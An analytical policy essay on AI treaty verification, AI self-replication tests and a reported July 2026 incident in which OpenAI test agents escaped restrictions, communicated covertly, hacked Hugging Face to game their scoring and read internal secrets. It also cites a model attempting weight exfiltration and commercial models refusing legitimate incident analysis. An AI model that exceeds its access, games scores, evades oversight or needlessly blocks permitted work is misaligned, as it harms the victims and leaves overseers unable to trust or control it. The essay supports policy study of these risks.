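The draft's weakest provision may be the one on inspecting suspected secret sites. The host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council unanimously approved the inspection. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to demand inspections, because the inspected country can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

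Each government would also rely on its own spies and satellites, and would probably treat a refusal to allow inspections as evidence of cheating. Rivals have accepted inspections before. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year under an arrangement that ran from 2011 to 2022. But those inspectors were counting missiles and warheads, which is easier than counting operations inside a computer.

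The draft also gives members far stronger remedies than the drug treaties do. It allows sanctions, and it accepts that a country might have to act pre-emptively to stop superintelligence. A credible threat would deter some violations, but it would also make a false alarm much more dangerous, particularly if the accused government could not examine the secret intelligence behind it.

Enforcing the research limits would require a good deal of surveillance. The measures Scher and colleagues list include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, polygraph tests and automated checks of what people ask AI models to do. They warn that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but argue that uncontrolled development could leave one company or government with unrivalled power. This is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close,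 but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger. Paying and protecting informants would be less intrusive and is probably the best place to start.

Under the treaty, countries would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and investors in AI companies would lose money. The number of cases could also burden regulators. Epoch AI finds that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models as training grows, so regulators must either handle the extra work or raise the threshold over time. Improvements in efficiency, however, are a reason to lower it. The treaty would reduce this extra work by preventing training runs from growing, but its inspectors would still have to approve every run above 10^22 operations.

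Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can develop it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making AI safe will probably take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show it is serious, then try to negotiate a deal such as the MIRI draft. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

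Amodei's concern about rivals is a strong objection to a long pause by one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. The objection is weaker against a treaty that includes China, provided each side can detect cheating by the other.

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages. Governments would first track chips and share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and later accept binding limits. This would cost less at first and give inspectors time to practise. But chipmakers would keep adding to the stock of chips that inspectors must eventually find, and training methods would keep improving until the research limits took effect.

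## AI self-replication: laboratory tests and the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

A limit on training compute would do little to stop AI systems from copying themselves, because copying requires no training. In May 2026, researchers showed that several models could break into a poorly protected computer and set up a working model there. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers, though nobody had asked them to. Both cases involved AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision.

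### Palisade Research's copying test

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a second machine and install a working model on it. Palisade Research, which ran the study, deliberately gave each target machine one simple security flaw and none of the extra defences that a company would normally have. The agents knew the target's address but had to find the flaw themselves. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

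| Model | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
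| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes as open weights, copied themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on their own servers, so Claude and GPT installed the larger Qwen model instead. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could break into a weak machine and set up software there. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which is probably much harder.

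The result for the smaller Qwen model may matter most for a ban. The model ran on a single Nvidia A100, a chip that preceded the H100 and rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Its success rate roughly matched that of GPT-5.4, a leading closed model released two months before the study, but with so few runs, either model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

Refusals lowered some of the results but would be a weak safeguard. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, but refusals depended partly on how the researchers worded the request. Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing.

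In another experiment, Air and colleagues used four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the smaller Qwen model one instruction on the first machine. It installed itself on the second, and each new copy then installed itself on the next. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, all four machines had working copies, and the researchers ended the experiment. They don't give a success rate for such chains. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first target to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

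### Would the copies spread?

Palisade also built a public simulator of what might happen outside the laboratory. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulation, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines as weak as those in the test, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. The true limit is probably lower, because the machines that Opus broke into ended up running Qwen, which was much worse at the task.

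Whether copies spread depends on how many successors each one makes before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy finds one suitable machine a day and succeeds in 6 percent of its attempts. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. In ten days the copy would make 0.6 successors on average, so the copies would eventually die out. At a success rate of 33 percent it would make 3.3, and the number of copies would grow quickly. If the machines' owners removed each copy after two days, the average at that same success rate would fall to about 0.7, and the copies would die out.

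The rate of one machine a day is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips, and they did not test whether the agents could find them. The arithmetic still suggests that a ban on replication could work despite some violations, if enforcers could find and remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

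### Ability and inclination

The agents in the study copied models because the researchers told them to. Air and colleagues tested whether the agents could do this, but not how often a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already measured some of the necessary skills. In 2025 its RepliBench tests divided replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power and installing a model. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But the institute scored each task separately, so a model could pass many of them and still fail the whole sequence. The institute measured a rise in success on replication tasks from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

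Other researchers have seen models try to copy their weights, mostly in situations designed to provoke it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that the company would retrain it to obey harmful requests. When given a chance to copy its weights out, the model tried in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. This is evidence that a model can attempt this, but not that models would often do so in ordinary use.

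Outside security experts were not very alarmed by the Palisade study. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, says that the agents performed fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at a Swiss business school, calls the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. Watkins thinks, probably rightly, that criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more immediate danger than a model that escapes by itself.

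The experts also pointed out that a large model is hard to move unnoticed. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size should stand out on a monitored office network. At one gigabit a second, though, the transfer would take only about 16 minutes, and machines with suitable chips are often in data centres, where companies routinely move files that large. The objection is much stronger for the biggest closed models, which need far more hardware.

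Palisade's targets were also much easier to break into than real systems, which was the best reason to doubt that the results applied outside the laboratory. Within two months, however, other agents had broken into well-defended systems.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The tests were supposed to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the restrictions, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

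| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised communication and internet use by agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and OpenAI staff let the tests continue |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI had repaired the affected system |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
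| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they altered the public models or datasets on its site, where a tampered model could have reached many users. The agents also used four accounts on other services and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

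METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, of which around 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of these agents could already produce the answers to their test questions by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI later found that its scoring did not check whether answers looked legitimate, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

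Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with the help of its own AI monitoring. It ended the attack two days later, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to identify itself as the source. In the meantime, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen passwords it had found during its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

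To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords. OpenAI stopped the tests and tightened its controls. The company later added, in its first public statement on the case (OpenAI, 2026), that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused one stage of training for models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

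OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so it might do less well against a different one. A monitor is also useful only if people act on its warnings, and OpenAI had at least two warnings before July and did not understand how serious they were.

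None of these accounts reports that the agents copied any model's weights or set up a copy of themselves elsewhere, though OpenAI's summary does not directly address whether they did. On the public evidence, this was hacking rather than self-replication, so a law that banned only replication would not have covered it. It was also much easier to stop than replication would have been, because the models were running on computers that OpenAI controlled and the company could end the attack by shutting down its own tests.

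Palisade's agents copied models onto weak machines, while OpenAI's agents broke into strong ones but did not copy a model. An agent that could break into strong machines and copy a model onto them would be much harder to contain.

### What regulators did

Legislators and prosecutors responded within weeks. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the incident. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

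European regulators took longer to respond. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office was looking into the matter. The inquiry covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which has also admitted that its models hacked real systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, with some arguing that its research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority.

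On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission would have even less control over models that companies use only internally.

Nearly five months after the intrusion, no regulator appears to have penalised OpenAI or ordered it to make changes. The company made changes voluntarily and had good commercial reasons to do so. A criminal who released a self-copying agent would have no such reasons and would not publish a report on the incident.

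### Published weights are beyond recall

A government can order a company to shut down a model that exists only on the company's servers, but it has no comparable power over open-weight models, because people in many countries have already downloaded the files. Hugging Face could delete its copy without affecting the others. At one byte per weight, the smaller Qwen model is a 27-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap memory stick and can run on a high-end gaming graphics card.

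Unlike drugs, open-weight models are not consumed when people use them, and the supply improves as developers publish better models. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

Chip controls could slow the training of stronger open-weight models, but they can't do much about models that are already public. A self-copying agent would not have to buy or smuggle chips, since it could use chips that somebody else had bought lawfully. The limits that governments and campaigners have discussed are also far too high to stop it. Even the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered could run 16 copies of the smaller Qwen model.

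Governments could also restrict the publication of new weights, and there is a reasonable case for testing powerful models before release. But a general ban would deprive defenders of a useful tool, as the July incident shows. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company.

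### The Conficker worm

Computer worms are the closest precedent for software that copies itself, and few spread as widely as Conficker. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft published a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Infected machines regularly checked a changing list of internet addresses for new instructions from the worm's makers.

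In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. They worked out which addresses the worm would check and registered or blocked them in advance. The worm's makers then released a version that could choose from 50,000 new addresses a day, and the group got help from address registries around the world. The group mostly kept the makers from controlling the infected machines. The makers still reached some machines by another route and installed spam software and fake antivirus programs on them, but later abandoned the network.

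The group had much less success in removing the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group took over the addresses. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect. Many owners probably never knew their computers were infected.

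Conficker could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas an AI model needs an expensive chip and a lot of memory, so an AI agent would have far fewer machines to infect, and their owners would be more likely to notice it. But it would be harder to stop in other ways. Each copy in Palisade's test had its own weights and instructions, so it did not need to contact anybody. Blocking internet addresses, the most successful part of the Conficker response, would not disable such a copy. The agents also found a different flaw on each machine, so one software fix would not protect all of them. The authorities would have to rely mainly on cleaning infected machines, which was the part of the Conficker response that failed.

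### Whom a ban could reach

Fines and prison deter people but not software, and knowing that an action is forbidden does not always stop a model. Fortune (2026) suggested soon after the July intrusion that the agents might not have thought of their work as cheating. But records OpenAI later published include one agent's reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. Some other agents refused to take part, so training has an effect, but it did not work reliably.

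Developers can greatly change how their models behave. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A ban on replication would therefore have to work through people who can change how a model behaves or where it runs.

Developers are the best place to start, because there are few of them and they control a model completely until they publish or lose its weights. A law could require them to test for replication, keep test models isolated and report escapes within days. It should not leave the tests to the companies' own policies, since those have become weaker. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, then removed it from the list. OpenAI moved it to a category that does not delay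 a model's release. A kill switch like the one in the House bill would help with models on a developer's own servers, but not with copies other people have downloaded.

Operators, the people who set an agent to work, are the natural targets for criminal penalties. Deliberately releasing a worm is already a crime in many countries, so a new law would matter most for people who start an agent carelessly and fail to supervise it. But operators can be hard to find. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records of what the attacker did and still could not tell who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. A careful criminal might never be identified, particularly if the agent was first run on a machine in a country that would not cooperate.

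Sites that distribute weights could refuse to host models that fail a replication test. This would take little effort to enforce because a few large sites handle much of the traffic. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, so removing a model there would take away an easy source. Removal would not affect people who had already downloaded the model, and other sites would probably continue to offer it.

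Cloud companies could do more once a copy is running, because they can switch off the machine. Palisade's four-machine chain used computers from three commercial providers. A law could require such companies to verify who rents their chips, watch for signs of unauthorised copying and respond to warnings within hours. Air and colleagues caution that many of these signs also appear in ordinary AI work, so companies would have to investigate many false alarms. Air and colleagues also estimate that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, which leaves little time for a person to check every alert. Cloud companies would probably need permission to suspend a machine automatically and apologise to the customer later if they were wrong.

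The owners of insecure machines would be the hardest group to regulate. They are victims as well as a source of risk, and judging by the Conficker worm, many would ignore advice to clean their computers. A government could begin with companies that own large numbers of AI chips. There are far fewer of them than there were owners of infected Windows computers, and they employ people who can install security fixes. Those fixes would protect many of the machines best suited to running a copy, but not the growing number of home computers that can run a small model.
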